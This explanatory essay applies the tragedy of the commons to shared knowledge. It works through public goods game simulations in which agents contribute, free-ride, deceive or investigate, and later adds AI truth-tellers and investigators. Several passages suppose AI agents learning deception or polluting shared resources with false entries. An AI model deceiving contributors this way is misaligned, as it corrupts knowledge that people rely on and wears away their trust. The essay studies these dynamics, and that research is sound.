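# How AI agents exploit and pollute shared knowledge: tragedies of the commons in mixed human and AI societies

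## Shared knowledge and the two ways to damage it

A knowledge commons is a body of information that many can use and no single user controls, together with the people and machines that maintain it. Examples include Wikipedia, open-source software, the scientific literature and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Some groups of AI agents (programs built around a language model that can search, write and act with little supervision) now keep shared notes of their own, which are also a knowledge commons. Only a few of the many people who use these resources help maintain them.

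Both AI agents and people can damage a knowledge commons by exploiting or polluting it. Exploitation means taking from the commons, or from the servers and labour behind it, without contributing a share of the upkeep. Pollution means adding false or worthless material, which makes true material harder to find or trust. Both ideas go back to a 1968 essay on overpopulation.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

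The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that people acting sensibly in their own interest can ruin something they all need. His example is a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, but the extra grazing leaves less grass for every herd, and he bears only a fraction of that loss. With ten equal herds he bears a tenth, so he profits even if the animal does nine times as much damage as it earns. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so the herds grow until the grass fails.

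Hardin then applied the argument in reverse to pollution, where people put something into the commons, such as sewage into a river or fumes into the air. A polluter's share of the harm costs him less than treating the waste would, so he dumps it. Hardin thought pollution was harder to prevent than overgrazing, because an owner can fence a pasture and will then take care of it, but nobody can readily fence the air. He therefore wanted laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it.

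Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying real fishers, farmers and herders, who often avoid the tragedy. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, trace Hardin's mistake to the words "open to all". A pasture that anyone may enter is an open-access resource, but many jointly owned pastures belong to a defined group that can exclude outsiders. Field studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems found groups that had excluded non-contributors, limited what each member could take, watched for cheating, and penalised repeat offences more heavily. Governments sometimes undid this work. Oregon and Washington stopped local salmon fishermen from limiting entry to their fishery in the early twentieth century, and many developing countries nationalised forests that they lacked the staff to guard.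 According to Wikipedia's article *Tragedy of the commons*, Hardin later said that his title should have specified an unregulated commons.

Self-government works in some contexts and fails in others, according to the law professor Brett Frischmann's summary of the field studies in Scientific American's *The Tragedy of the Commons, Revisited*. Rules also have their own problem with free-riders, who enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it. People gain from a good rule even if they did none of the work of agreeing on it, and from a watchman even if they never stand watch.

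Laboratory experiments suggest when to expect each outcome. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that isolated, anonymous people take too much from a shared resource, and that letting them talk reduces the overuse and raises their joint earnings. An automated visitor to a website, or someone posting from a throwaway account, seems more like these isolated subjects than like villagers who have known each other for years.

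### What a reader uses up

Knowledge seems unlikely to suffer a tragedy of the commons, because an article one person reads is still there for the next. Thomas Jefferson wrote that whoever receives an idea from him "receives instruction himself without lessening mine", a line Levine quotes in a chapter on knowledge as a commons.

Ostrom classified goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and by how hard it is to keep people out. A fishery is a common-pool resource because it is hard to close off and every fish caught leaves fewer for others. Knowledge is also hard to close off, but using it does not reduce it, so Ostrom classed it as a public good, along with national defence and weather forecasts. Hess and Ostrom's table, however, lists libraries as common-pool resources. The classifications differ because "knowledge" can refer to ideas, the artifacts that carry them, or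 the facilities that store those artifacts. Any number of people can use an idea without depleting it. An artifact, such as a book or a database, may degrade with use. A facility, such as a library, an archive or the internet, has limited capacity and decays unless somebody pays to maintain it.

Server capacity is the most obvious thing that readers can use up. Each page request takes some processing and bandwidth, as the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has found with automated traffic.

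The time people have to check and correct material is also scarce. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits Hess and Ostrom's later work with adding that the labour that maintains the quality of a knowledge commons can run short or become congested, just as its infrastructure can. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) applies this idea to programming. A contributor can generate code in minutes with an AI tool, but a reviewer with the right expertise then has to work out whether it is any good. The contributor gets the credit while the reviewer, often a volunteer, bears the burden, so reviewers' time can be overused in the same way as the grass in Hardin's shared pasture.

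Worthless pages take up readers' limited attention, leaving less for good ones. Pollution also wears down readers' trust. If they cannot tell false entries from true ones, a false entry lowers the value of the true entries around it. Baltes and colleagues describe both problems in software. Learners copy errors from degraded tutorials before they know enough to spot them, and contributors who don't check their own work risk making reviewers unwilling to look at it.

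Finally, people can lose the motive to contribute, which can damage shared knowledge without any false statements or overloaded servers. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) examines a mathematical model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which AI agents give people what they would otherwise have learned by their own effort, but don't replenish the knowledge that everyone shares. If people cut back their effort sharply enough in response, the shared stock can settle at a low level, and a more accurate AI can then leave people worse off. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that nobody has measured the size of this response, on which the result depends. It also disputes the model's assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge itself, but still treats the harm as credible.

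### The tragedy of the digital commons

In *The tragedy of the digital commons*, Greco and Floridi (2004) applied the distinction between exploitation and pollution to the internet, well before AI agents were active there. They worried that bringing many more people online, a goal they supported, would recreate Hardin's problem. Their example of exploitation was bandwidth, because each user takes as much as the connection allows and notices the other users only when it slows down. Their example of pollution was spam, which by the estimate they cite already made up more than 45% of email traffic.

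Greco and Floridi also extended the argument to artificial agents, by which they meant programs such as worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine. The copies consume bandwidth, which is exploitation, and fill the network with redundant data, which is pollution. They make an exception for a worm that checks the network's security, whose data do not count as pollution. Whether data pollute therefore depends on what they are worth, but the worm uses the same bandwidth either way.

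People currently disagree about whether a padded, AI-assisted report of a real bug is slop. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, has reported that invented security reports have largely disappeared, but that accurate AI-assisted ones still arrive in high volume and often run to hundreds of convoluted lines. Stenberg does not call these slop, because the bugs are real. Baltes and colleagues think the padding is slop, because it adds work without giving the reviewer any information. Both views can be right, since the finding is a contribution and the padding is a small amount of pollution. The whole report also takes up the time of the same few reviewers.

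Greco and Floridi were stricter than some earlier researchers about what counts as a tragedy. Adar and Huberman had studied Gnutella, a file-sharing network, and found that about 70% of its users shared no files, while 1% of the sharing computers supplied about half of all answers to requests. They called this a tragedy of the digital commons. Greco and Floridi replied that downloading a file does not remove it, so users who never share miss a chance to improve the network but do not destroy anything.

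That reply seems hasty. Adar and Huberman also reported that steady demand overloaded the few computers that did share, and Greco and Floridi count that kind of capacity as exhaustible when they discuss bandwidth. The reply works better for a resource that needs no upkeep. An encyclopedia goes out of date and software needs repair, so if the people doing that work get no help and give up, the result is a decline and not only a missed opportunity.

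They also considered artificial agents the easier half of the problem, since engineers could in principle build well-behaved ones without creating a new dilemma. This is plausible for worms, which hardly anyone wants. It is less plausible for an AI agent that fetches pages to answer a person's question, because a site that blocks the agent also turns away a reader.

### Five players and a pot

Economists use public goods games to study the temptation to let others do the work. Players may contribute to a pot that is worth more than the sum of their contributions and that all of them share. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) treats knowledge as the public good in such a game. In its basic settings, five players may each contribute 1, and the organiser triples the pot and splits it equally among all five, whether or not they contributed.

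If everyone contributes, the pot holds 5, grows to 15 and returns 3 to each player, a net gain of 2. If one player withholds, the pot grows to 12 and each player receives 2.4, which is a net gain of 2.4 for the player who withheld and 1.4 for the others. If all five withhold, each gets 0.

| Contributors out of five | Each contributor nets | Each free-rider nets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | – |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
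| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If there are M players, each contribution is c and the multiplier is r, each player receives r × c × (number of contributors) / M. With five players and a multiplier of 3, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.6 of it. That player loses 0.4 whatever the others do, while the other four gain 2.4 between them. Players are tempted to withhold whenever the multiplier is smaller than the number of players, a condition easily met on a public site with millions of readers.

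The table also shows that two contributors in a group with three free-riders still do slightly better than they would with no pot. A commons can therefore support a good deal of free-riding if its contributors tolerate it. They may not, since each of them would gain 0.4 by no longer contributing.

The game models exploitation better than pollution, because the worst a player can do is contribute nothing. Suppose one player's false entry cancels out one of the four true ones. The pot then grows to only 9, and each player gets 1.8, which is less than the 2.4 the polluter would have got by contributing nothing. A purely self-interested player would pollute only for a reward outside the game, such as advertising income, a bug bounty or a longer list of publications, or because checking the entry first was too much trouble.

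### Defection, deception and honest error

A defector openly withholds a contribution, while a deceiver passes on information meant to make others believe something false. Sarkadi and colleagues add deceivers to the public goods game and study them by simulation. In this game, deceivers appear to contribute, so they get a contributor's reputation along with a free-rider's earnings. Someone who contributes a falsehood in good faith is neither a defector nor a deceiver. For example, an editor may miscopy a date, or a language model may supply a nonexistent reference because the words fit the pattern of its training data.

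Of these, only deception requires an intent to mislead or, in a machine, a learned policy (a rule linking situations to actions) that has the same effect. If training rewarded an agent for messages that left other agents with false beliefs, the agent may keep sending them, and an observer can call that deception without deciding whether the agent has intentions in the human sense. The pattern of an agent's falsehoods is some evidence of whether it is deceiving. Honest errors should sometimes hurt the agent that makes them, while a deceiver's falsehoods tend to benefit it and should become rarer when lying no longer does.

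Defectors, deceivers and honest contributors who make mistakes may do the same damage to an encyclopedia, but they call for different remedies. A record of who has contributed is enough to identify a defector, but it doesn't help against a deceiver, whose contributions look fine until someone makes the effort to check them. An honest contributor who makes a mistake needs a correction, and a heavy penalty may only drive that person away.

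### Whether the tragedy applies to knowledge at all

There is a reasonable case that the tragedy of the commons does not apply to knowledge. Pollock's *The Knowledge Commons is Different* accepts the comparison with older commons but insists on a fundamental difference. *Digital commons*, an article defining the term, states that overuse does not affect free software or Wikipedia, though undersupply and pollution can still threaten them. *A Knowledge Producer's View on the Knowledge Commons* (Noual, 2023) sets out the objection most fully. Hardin's conclusion requires that one person's use leaves less for others and that it is difficult to keep people out. Knowledge does not meet the first condition, and more users may even help, since people in an educated society find it easier to learn.

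Noual then argues that this is how things look to a consumer of existing knowledge. Producers compete for readers' attention, which is limited. Noual quotes Herbert Simon's line that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Someone working through difficult mathematics cannot take in an article on AI at the same time, and nobody can save today's attention for next week. Phones and networks also make it hard to stop any producer from competing for that attention, so both of Hardin's conditions hold after all.

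Noual doubts that this tragedy is as hopeless as Hardin thought. Hardin held that such problems have no technical solution and need a change in morals. Noual proposes a technical solution, a format for recording knowledge as small linked pieces (a question, an answer, a qualification). People could then attach a new point to what already exists instead of writing another document that repeats most of it. This would help reduce redundancy among people who want to be understood. It is less clear how it would affect contributors who gain by producing more, since they have no reason to condense what they write.

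The need for upkeep also answers the objection, and this answer does not depend on attention. Copies are almost free, but keeping the original accurate and online takes substantial work. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) criticises AI developers for treating the digital commons as something they can draw on forever at no cost, when maintaining it takes extensive labour and resources.

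How much this matters for AI agents depends partly on who does the checking. Baltes and colleagues argue that as long as a human has to approve any part of the contributions, total review time grows with their number, even if better models make each review quicker. They favour using software for more of the work where it could produce results that a person can confirm quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports. They are warier of AI tools that comment on code, because reviewers also have to verify the comments and a tool may repeat the mistakes of the tool that wrote the code.

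## A simulated society in which some contributors lie

Checking what others contribute takes effort that falls on the checker alone. Sarkadi and colleagues built their 2021 simulation around this problem. Simple software agents played the public goods game thousands of times, and the researchers recorded which behaviors spread. Some agents contributed, some openly withheld, some lied, and some gave up some of their own payoff to catch the rest. A population that had kept open free-riding under control stopped cooperating when agents lied, and only one of four policing arrangements restored cooperation.

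### Nine ways to behave

The simulation adapts a model from *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010), which compared two ways of paying for punishment. With peer punishment, an agent pays each time it fines a free-rider. With pool punishment, agents pay into a common fund before the game, much as taxpayers fund a police force, even if nobody then misbehaves. Both systems attract second-order free-riders, who contribute to the shared good but leave the punishing to others.

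Sarkadi and colleagues kept these strategies and added deceivers, investigators (which they call "interrogators") and two hybrids that both investigate and punish. They also charged plain cooperators a small tax, which the policing agents shared. The amounts below are in the same units as the contribution, which is 1.

| Strategy | Contributes? | What else it pays or receives |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Yes | Pays a tax of 0.5 towards policing |
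| Defector | No | Pays a fine of 0.7 to each punisher it meets |
| Loner | Stays out of the game | Receives a fixed 0.3 |
| Peer punisher | Yes | Pays 0.7 for each defector it fines |
| Pool punisher | Yes | Pays a flat 0.7 in advance |
| Deceiver | No, but appears to | Escapes the fines for defection, pays the cost of deception |
| Investigator | Yes | Pays 0.5 for each agent it questions, plus the cost of penalising deceivers |
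| Peer hybrid | Yes | Does the work of a peer punisher and an investigator, and pays for both |
| Pool hybrid | Yes | Does the work of a pool punisher and an investigator, and pays for both |

Punishers cannot fine deceivers, because deceivers look like contributors. Investigators can fine them, but don't fine open defectors. Loners give the population a way out of total free-riding. When nobody contributes, the pot is empty, so agents do better by staying out and receiving 0.3. Contributors can then gain a foothold again among the loners.

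### The price of a lie

Each game draws five agents from a population of 100. Sarkadi and colleagues calculate what each strategy earns on average, given the mix of strategies in the population. Everyone who takes part expects the same payout from the pot:

payout = c × r × (N − F − L − 1) / (N − L − 1)

Here c is the contribution (1), r is the multiplier (3), N is the size of the population (100), F is the number of free-riders and L is the number of loners. The fraction is the share of contributors among the other participants, as a contributor would count them. The formula leaves out the player's own contribution, so an agent that contributes gives up the full 1. In the five-player pot of the previous section, it would have got 0.6 of that back. (A further term covers the chance that the other four agents are all loners, in which case there is no game and the agent receives 0.3.)

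A deceiver receives the payout, keeps its contribution, and pays a cost of deception made up of two parts:

cognitive load = (number of agents to deceive) × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill)

leakage = (number of investigators) × (1 − skill) × (fine for deception)

Cognitive load is the mental effort of keeping up the pretence. Leakage is the evidence that a deceiver lets slip, and it harms the deceiver only if an investigator is there to notice. Skill measures how well the deceiver communicates, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline skill is 0.5 and the baseline fine is 0.8.

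Trust is the share of the population that does not openly defect, (N − number of defectors) / N. Sarkadi and colleagues base it on truth-default theory, the psychological theory that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. Lying is easy when defectors are rare, because nobody is on guard, and gets harder as defectors become more common and everyone grows warier.

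Suppose the population consists of 50 cooperators, 20 defectors, 20 deceivers and 10 investigators, and trust is 0.8. A deceiver must convince 80 agents, including the other deceivers, which it mistakes for cooperators. Its cognitive load is 80 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 8 and its leakage is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4, for a total of 12. But an agent meets only four of the other 99 in each game. Deceiving therefore lowers the deceiver's expected payoff by 12 × 4/99, or about 0.48, which is less than the contribution of 1 it avoids.

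An investigator does badly in the same population. It spends 0.5 to question each of the 50 cooperators and 20 deceivers, and an average of 0.25 to penalise each deceiver, since at a skill of 0.5 it catches only half of them. This totals 40, or about 1.62 per game, and more than 60% of it is spent questioning honest cooperators. The investigator's share of the tax brings in 0.10. After the payout and its own contribution, it is left with −0.73, while a cooperator earns 0.77, a deceiver 1.30 and an open defector 1.79, as there are no punishers.

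Under this definition, only open defection lowers trust, so a population of 100 deceivers would count as perfectly trusting. This may be reasonable while the lies are undiscovered, but it doesn't account for the loss of trust that follows once readers discover them.

### Six games

Sarkadi and colleagues ran six versions of the game, each with a different set of strategies. Each run lasts 100,000 rounds and starts with all 100 agents as defectors. After each round, an agent may copy the strategy of another that earns more, and it switches strategy at random with probability 0.001. They repeated every version 1,000 times under each of two settings for social learning. Under the strong setting, an agent always copies the better strategy. Under the weaker one, it usually does, but it can make mistakes when two strategies earn nearly the same.

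The table gives the average share of the population that followed a cooperative strategy, including policing, and the average share that free-rode. Loners make up the rest.

| Policing available | Deception possible? | Cooperative, strong learning | Free-riding, strong learning | Cooperative, weaker learning | Free-riding, weaker learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer and pool punishers | No | 0.99 | 0.0 | 0.99 | 0.0 |
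| Peer and pool punishers | Yes | 0.195 | 0.618 | 0.193 | 0.618 |
| Pool punishers and separate investigators | Yes | 0.187 | 0.594 | 0.187 | 0.592 |
| Peer punishers and separate investigators | Yes | 0.203 | 0.599 | 0.202 | 0.601 |
| Pool hybrids | Yes | 0.134 | 0.602 | 0.139 | 0.601 |
| Peer hybrids | Yes | 0.77 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.493 |

Without deception, peer punishers take over almost completely because they pay nothing when there is no one to fine, while plain cooperators, who leave punishment to others, still pay the tax.

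Deception then undoes all of this, because in this model lying reduces an agent's payoff least when there are no open defectors. In a population of 99 peer punishers and one deceiver, there are no defectors, so trust is 1 and the cognitive load is zero, and there are no investigators, so there is no leakage. Lying therefore takes nothing from the deceiver's payoff, which exceeds each punisher's by the full contribution of 1. Other agents copy the deceiver, the number of punishers falls, and open defectors return. At the end, defectors make up 32% of the population and deceivers 29%.

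Adding separate investigators hardly helps. When they are paired with pool punishers, the share of deceivers falls from 29% to 21%, but the share of defectors rises from 32% to 38%. Pairing them with peer punishers works no better overall. Investigators never exceed about 5% of the population in either game, as expected from the costs worked out above.

### Why the peer hybrids hold on

Peer hybrids succeed under strong social learning because their costs fall as they spread. They question only cooperators and deceivers and fine only defectors, so once nearly everyone is a peer hybrid, there is hardly anyone left to question or fine. A newcomer that free-rides, however, faces 99 peer hybrids that can question or fine it. By the published formulas, a lone defector would lose an average of 2.8 in fines and a lone deceiver would lose an average of 1.6, both more than the 1 they save by not contributing.

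Pool hybrids punish deceivers just as severely, but each pays a flat fee of 0.7 whether or not anyone misbehaves. A lone cooperator among them skips the fee and earns about 0.7 more than they do. A lone deceiver is also slightly better off than the hybrids, since it pays 1.6 while they pay 1.7 in contribution and fee combined. Sarkadi and colleagues found that cooperation began to recover only when the fine for deception exceeded 800, a thousand times its basic value.

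Results for peer hybrids also varied considerably between runs. Their average share was 0.742, with a standard deviation of 0.279, so "restored" describes the average better than it describes every run.

The gap between 0.77 and 0.278 needs more explanation because the weaker imitation setting isn't very weak. Sarkadi and colleagues set the strength of imitation at 1,000. *Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014), which presents a related model of deception, uses a value equivalent to 10 and describes its agents as readily imitating whoever performs better. The two settings give practically the same figures in five of the six games, and only the results for the peer hybrids are sensitive to the difference.

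A near-tie in the payoffs probably explains this. When one plain cooperator is among 99 peer hybrids, the cooperator loses 0.5 to the tax and each hybrid loses 0.5 by questioning the cooperator, so the two losses cancel. The hybrids stay ahead only through their shares of the tax, worth about 0.0002 per game. Under strong social learning that is enough, and the cooperator always becomes a hybrid. With a learning strength of 1,000 and the copying rule that Szolnoki and Perc use, the odds of that switch are only about 55 to 45. If the cooperator's strategy spreads to a second agent instead, the hybrids have two agents to question and fall behind by about 0.02. Cooperators then multiply, policing declines, and deceivers can return.

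This explanation follows from arithmetic on the formulas. Sarkadi and colleagues do not give it, but it fits their finding that a higher tax on cooperators favours the peer hybrids. They take the result to mean that real-world agents need to learn quickly how to identify and punish deceivers. That may be good advice, but the simulation gives it little support if the difference depends on two parameters both being 0.5. It would be worth rerunning the game with a tax of 0.6 to check this.

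### Skilled deceivers

Both parts of the cost of deception are multiplied by (1 − skill), so the cost approaches zero as skill approaches 1, regardless of the number of investigators or the size of the fine. Investigators get no such reduction and lose 0.5 for questioning an agent even if the agent reveals nothing. Sarkadi and colleagues report that deception becomes the stable strategy at maximum skill, both in the game without investigators and in the one with peer hybrids.

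Deception may become profitable well before skill reaches its maximum. A lone deceiver in a population of peer hybrids expects to pay 4 × (1 − skill) × fine, because it meets four of them per game and there are no defectors to add to its cognitive load. With the basic fine of 0.8, this drops below the contribution it saves once skill passes about 0.69. A fine ten times as large raises the threshold to about 0.97. Heavier fines can therefore offset much of a deceiver's skill, but they cannot deter a perfectly skilled deceiver, which is never caught.

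In the simulation, deceivers have a fixed level of skill and investigators have no corresponding skill to counter it. In practice both sides improve, and the difference between their skills is what matters. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose AI agents that work as editors or investigative journalists and match the abilities of deceptive agents. They also acknowledge that such an agent would have to understand deception well enough to practise it.

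### Central and decentralised policing

Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that societies should avoid centralised regulation of public knowledge and let agents investigate one another. One of their examples is Silk Road, an illegal online market whose users publicly checked sellers' past claims and earned rewards for exposing bad ones. Another is WT.Social, a network launched by Wikipedia's founder Jimmy Wales, where users could remove material themselves. They contrast these with Facebook and Instagram, where the company makes such decisions.

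The simulation supports the narrower conclusion that a flat fee for punishment is hard to sustain when others can decline to pay it. Pool hybrids and peer hybrids investigate in the same way, one agent at a time and at the same price. They differ in how they pay to punish defectors, since pool hybrids pay a flat fee in advance and peer hybrids pay for each fine they impose. The pool version has no authority that sets common rules, keeps records or spreads its costs over many cases.

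Earlier models dealt with that weakness. In the work of Sigmund and colleagues, pool punishment can win if the authority also punishes those who do not pay for it. Sarkadi and colleagues replaced this second-order punishment, the feature that had made central policing work, with the tax on cooperators. The tax is about 0.02 per game, far too little to make anyone prefer a fee of 0.7.

Corruption is another argument against central authority. Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues (2013), in *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society*, kept the punishment of non-payers and added agents that bribe the authority instead of contributing. With severe central punishment, pool punishers ended up as 35% of the population, loners 20% and bribers 19%. Severe punishment had driven out the peer punishers, who would otherwise have punished the bribers. When the central authority was weak, peer punishers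 made up 93% of the population and cooperation survived.

The best result came when Abdallah and colleagues added agents that both paid into the central fund and punished free-riders themselves. These agents came to make up 96% of the population even when central punishment was severe. This supports having both kinds of policing more strongly than it supports doing without a centre. The researchers also mention that institutions could cancel out individual errors by combining many people's views on whom to punish, but their model omits this advantage. Alex Rutherford and Iyad Rahwan worked on both this model and the 2021 one, and the models share many parameters, so the two results are not fully independent.

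People do not necessarily want decentralised punishment either. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* reports a laboratory test in which people preferred punishment through a shared fund to punishing each other directly. Its introduction notes that people will reprimand a wrongdoer when little is at stake, but that commuters hardly ever assault fare-dodgers. Peer policing is presumably safer on a website than on a train, but a volunteer who challenges a determined spammer still risks harassment for little gain.

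Better detection may not always help. Szolnoki and Perc placed their agents on a grid, where each plays only with its four neighbours. Cooperators recognise open defectors with some probability, but deceivers give up part of their payoff to look like cooperators and always fool them. Over part of the range, better recognition of defectors left the share of cooperators almost unchanged, because deceivers took the defectors' place. Making deceivers give up more sometimes even increased their number. Open defectors spread by replacing deceivers, so when deceivers became scarcer, the defectors declined too, and the deceivers lost their main rivals. The deceivers died out only when they had to give up enough of their payoff.

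Their model is simpler than the 2021 one and has no investigators, but in both, one kind of free-riding replaces another. In the 2021 model, investigators paired with pool punishers reduced deception, but open defection rose. Policing that targets one kind of free-rider may mostly change how agents free-ride.

### When a lie does damage

The payout formula accounts for both defectors and deceivers through the same number, F, so a false entry reduces the pot exactly as much as a missing one. The simulation, like the basic game, therefore covers exploitation but not pollution. Sarkadi and colleagues use both words when they discuss fake news, but in their game a lie doesn't make other entries harder to find or trust.

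A small extension, which is not in the 2021 model, shows what changes if lies do harm. Go back to a group of M players who share the whole pot, including the return on their own contributions. Suppose that a lie not only fails to add c but also removes an amount d from the pot before the multiplication. An agent that lies instead of contributing keeps c, and it loses its share of both the missing contribution and the damage. Its net gain is

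c − (r/M) × (c + d)

With c = 1, r = 3 and five players, this is positive as long as d is below about 0.67. A lie that cancels one whole true entry (d = 1) leaves the liar 0.2 worse off than if it had contributed. With 100 players the limit rises to about 32, because the liar bears only a hundredth of the damage. A lie that cancels ten true entries then leaves the liar 0.67 better off than if it had contributed, while each of the other 99 players loses 0.33, a total of nearly 33.

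This result depends heavily on the fixed multiplier of 3. With a fixed multiplier, each entry is worth less to each member as the group grows. That suits a pot of money better than an encyclopedia, where an article is just as useful to the millionth reader. If an entry's value to each member stays the same as the group grows, group size no longer matters, and lying pays only if the liar has little use for the entries it damages. This is still true in many real cases. For example, someone who plants an advertisement in an article about a disease probably wasn't going to consult the article.

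The published payoff formulas favour liars even more. They leave out a player's own effect on the pot, so if a lie did damage, the liar would bear none of it. The gain from lying instead of contributing would be the full 1, minus the cost of deception, for any value of d.

A selfish agent also still does better by contributing nothing than by lying, unless lying brings some other advantage, such as escaping a fine. The damage from a lie reduces the liar's own share by (r/M) × d, which with d = 1 is 0.6 among five players but only 0.03 among 100. In the larger group, even a small penalty for visible non-contributors can therefore make it worthwhile to submit something false, if lying takes little effort. A rule that everyone must contribute, with no check on the contributions, could lead agents that would otherwise have contributed nothing to pollute the shared knowledge with false contributions.

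Other models treat lies as harmful from the start. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) studied agents that decide whom to help based on reputations, which they learn partly through gossip. Some agents misreport reputations, and honest agents who believe them pass the errors on. Cooperation collapsed in almost all runs. Even with 80% of the agents honest at the start, it survived in only 96 of 1,700 runs under the most resilient of four rules for judging behaviour, and in none under the least resilient. Nothing sustained honesty, because agents gained no benefit from telling the truth about a third party.

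Sarkadi and colleagues recommend mutual investigation as a remedy, but their real-world examples of it rely on reputations, and a public record of who has been reliable is itself a knowledge commons that deceivers can pollute. In the 2021 game, an investigator gives up some of its payoff to learn the truth about an agent and does not depend on anyone's word. A reputation system would work as well only if its users could check the record in a comparable way, such as through an edit history that nobody can alter.

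*Information-theoretic models of deception* distinguishes lies that make others less certain from lies that make them believe something false. In its simulations, even a very small group of deceivers that appeared only briefly could shift a population towards exploitation. Whether deceivers could establish themselves depended heavily on how much deceiving reduced their payoff. Cheap text generation therefore seems worth worrying about, though the grid model of Szolnoki and Perc does not show a steady relation between how much deceit reduces a deceiver's payoff and how common deceit is.

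### Agents of no particular kind

The 2021 simulation does not distinguish between human and artificial agents. All 100 agents have the same options and copy whoever earns more, and every deceiver is equally skilled. The results therefore cannot show whether a commons fares worse as more of its contributors are machines, or whether people and machines respond differently to policing. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) does give AI agents distinct roles, as truth-tellers or investigators.

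Sarkadi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that machines risk picking up deceptive behaviour from their dealings with other agents. The simulation assumes that agents copy whatever behaviour succeeds, so it can show what would happen if AI agents learned this way, but it isn't evidence that they do. An agent built on a language model gets most of its behaviour from its training and its operator's instructions. An operator who earns money from false entries may keep the agent running even if it does badly by the game's standards.

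The drawbacks of lying would probably also differ for a program. Cognitive load grows with the number of agents being deceived, which makes sense for a person keeping a story straight with many acquaintances. A program can post one false page for any number of readers with no extra effort, so only leakage would limit its lying.

Checking may also get cheaper, but this alone would not solve the investigators' problem. In the example with 10 investigators, cutting the price of a question from 0.5 to 0.05 raises an investigator's earnings from −0.73 to 0.55, which is still less than the 0.77 earned by a cooperator who leaves the checking to others. Someone would have to pay the investigators more, or keep them at work regardless of what they earn.

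Finally, investigators in the simulation never penalise an honest agent by mistake, though real checkers do. Sarkadi and colleagues cite their own earlier work in which a listener was so sceptical that it drew a false conclusion from a truthful message. If honest contributors were sometimes fined, contributing would be less attractive relative to staying out, and the 0.77 would presumably be lower.

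## Adding truthful and investigating AI agents to a population with deceivers

Investigators stayed rare in most of the 2021 games because checking others left them worse off than agents that didn't check. An AI agent, however, can keep doing a job that leaves it worse off for as long as its operator pays to run it. One could therefore add AI agents that always tell the truth or always check what others say, and researchers have since modelled both. In their simulations, the investigators help, but agents that only tell the truth can increase deception among everyone else.

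### Trusting strangers less

In *Self-Governing Hybrid Societies and Deception*, Sarkadi (2024) studied whether hybrid societies, in which humans and machines adapt to one another's behaviour, can control deception even during a large-scale attack, or will end in a tragedy of the digital commons. Like the 2021 work, the study used simulated agents and public goods games, and it assumed that the agents have only a limited ability to adapt.

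Cooperation can recover and last only if agents lower their truth-default, according to *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, a 2026 paper by Zhao Song, Sarkadi and The Anh Han. Agents must allow for possible deception when deciding how far to trust a stranger, instead of becoming wary only after open defection, as agents did in the 2021 simulation. Song and colleagues add that this suspicion is mentally demanding. It would also fall on honest newcomers, whom any open project needs.

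*Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) reviews the psychology of how people detect lies. Researchers now largely agree that a speaker's manner, such as fleeting facial expressions, reveals deception only slightly better than chance. Truth-default theory puts more weight on comparing what someone says with what the listener knows about the context. This comparison suits written contributions from AI agents, which have no facial expressions to read, but it requires a checker who knows the subject.

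People in a hybrid society also adapt to machines, sometimes for the worse. Sarkadi cites research in which more experienced negotiators were more willing to endorse deception by the AI agents representing them. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Köbis and others, which found that delegating tasks to AI can increase dishonest behaviour.

### The Deceiver's Game

The network study builds on the Deceiver's Game from *The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024). Agents in this game meet in pairs, with no shared pot, and follow one of three strategies. Deceivers say whatever will give others false beliefs, even if it is true. Truth-tellers are honest but don't check what others say. Investigators are honest and also spend resources to verify others' claims.

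The payoffs depend on the benefit of deceiving a truth-teller (β), the cost of investigating (γ) and the cost of deceiving (θ). Song and colleagues take β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25 from the original game and use θ = 0.4 for their main experiments. When two agents with the same strategy meet, both get 0. The payoffs for the other pairings are as follows.

| Meeting | Winner | Winner's payoff | At θ = 0.4 |
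|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver and truth-teller | Deceiver | β − θ | 0.10 |
| Investigator and deceiver | Investigator | θ − γ | 0.15 |
| Truth-teller and investigator | Truth-teller | γ | 0.25 |

The payoffs measure how far one agent comes out ahead of the other, so the loser's payoff is the winner's with a minus sign. A truth-teller receives nothing from an investigator, but the investigator loses 0.25 by checking an honest claim and so ends up 0.25 behind. When an investigator meets a deceiver, the investigator loses 0.25 by checking and the deceiver loses 0.4 on the failed lie, so the investigator ends up 0.15 ahead.

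Each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. Deceivers spread among truth-tellers, investigators spread among deceivers, and truth-tellers then spread among investigators because they don't spend effort on checking.

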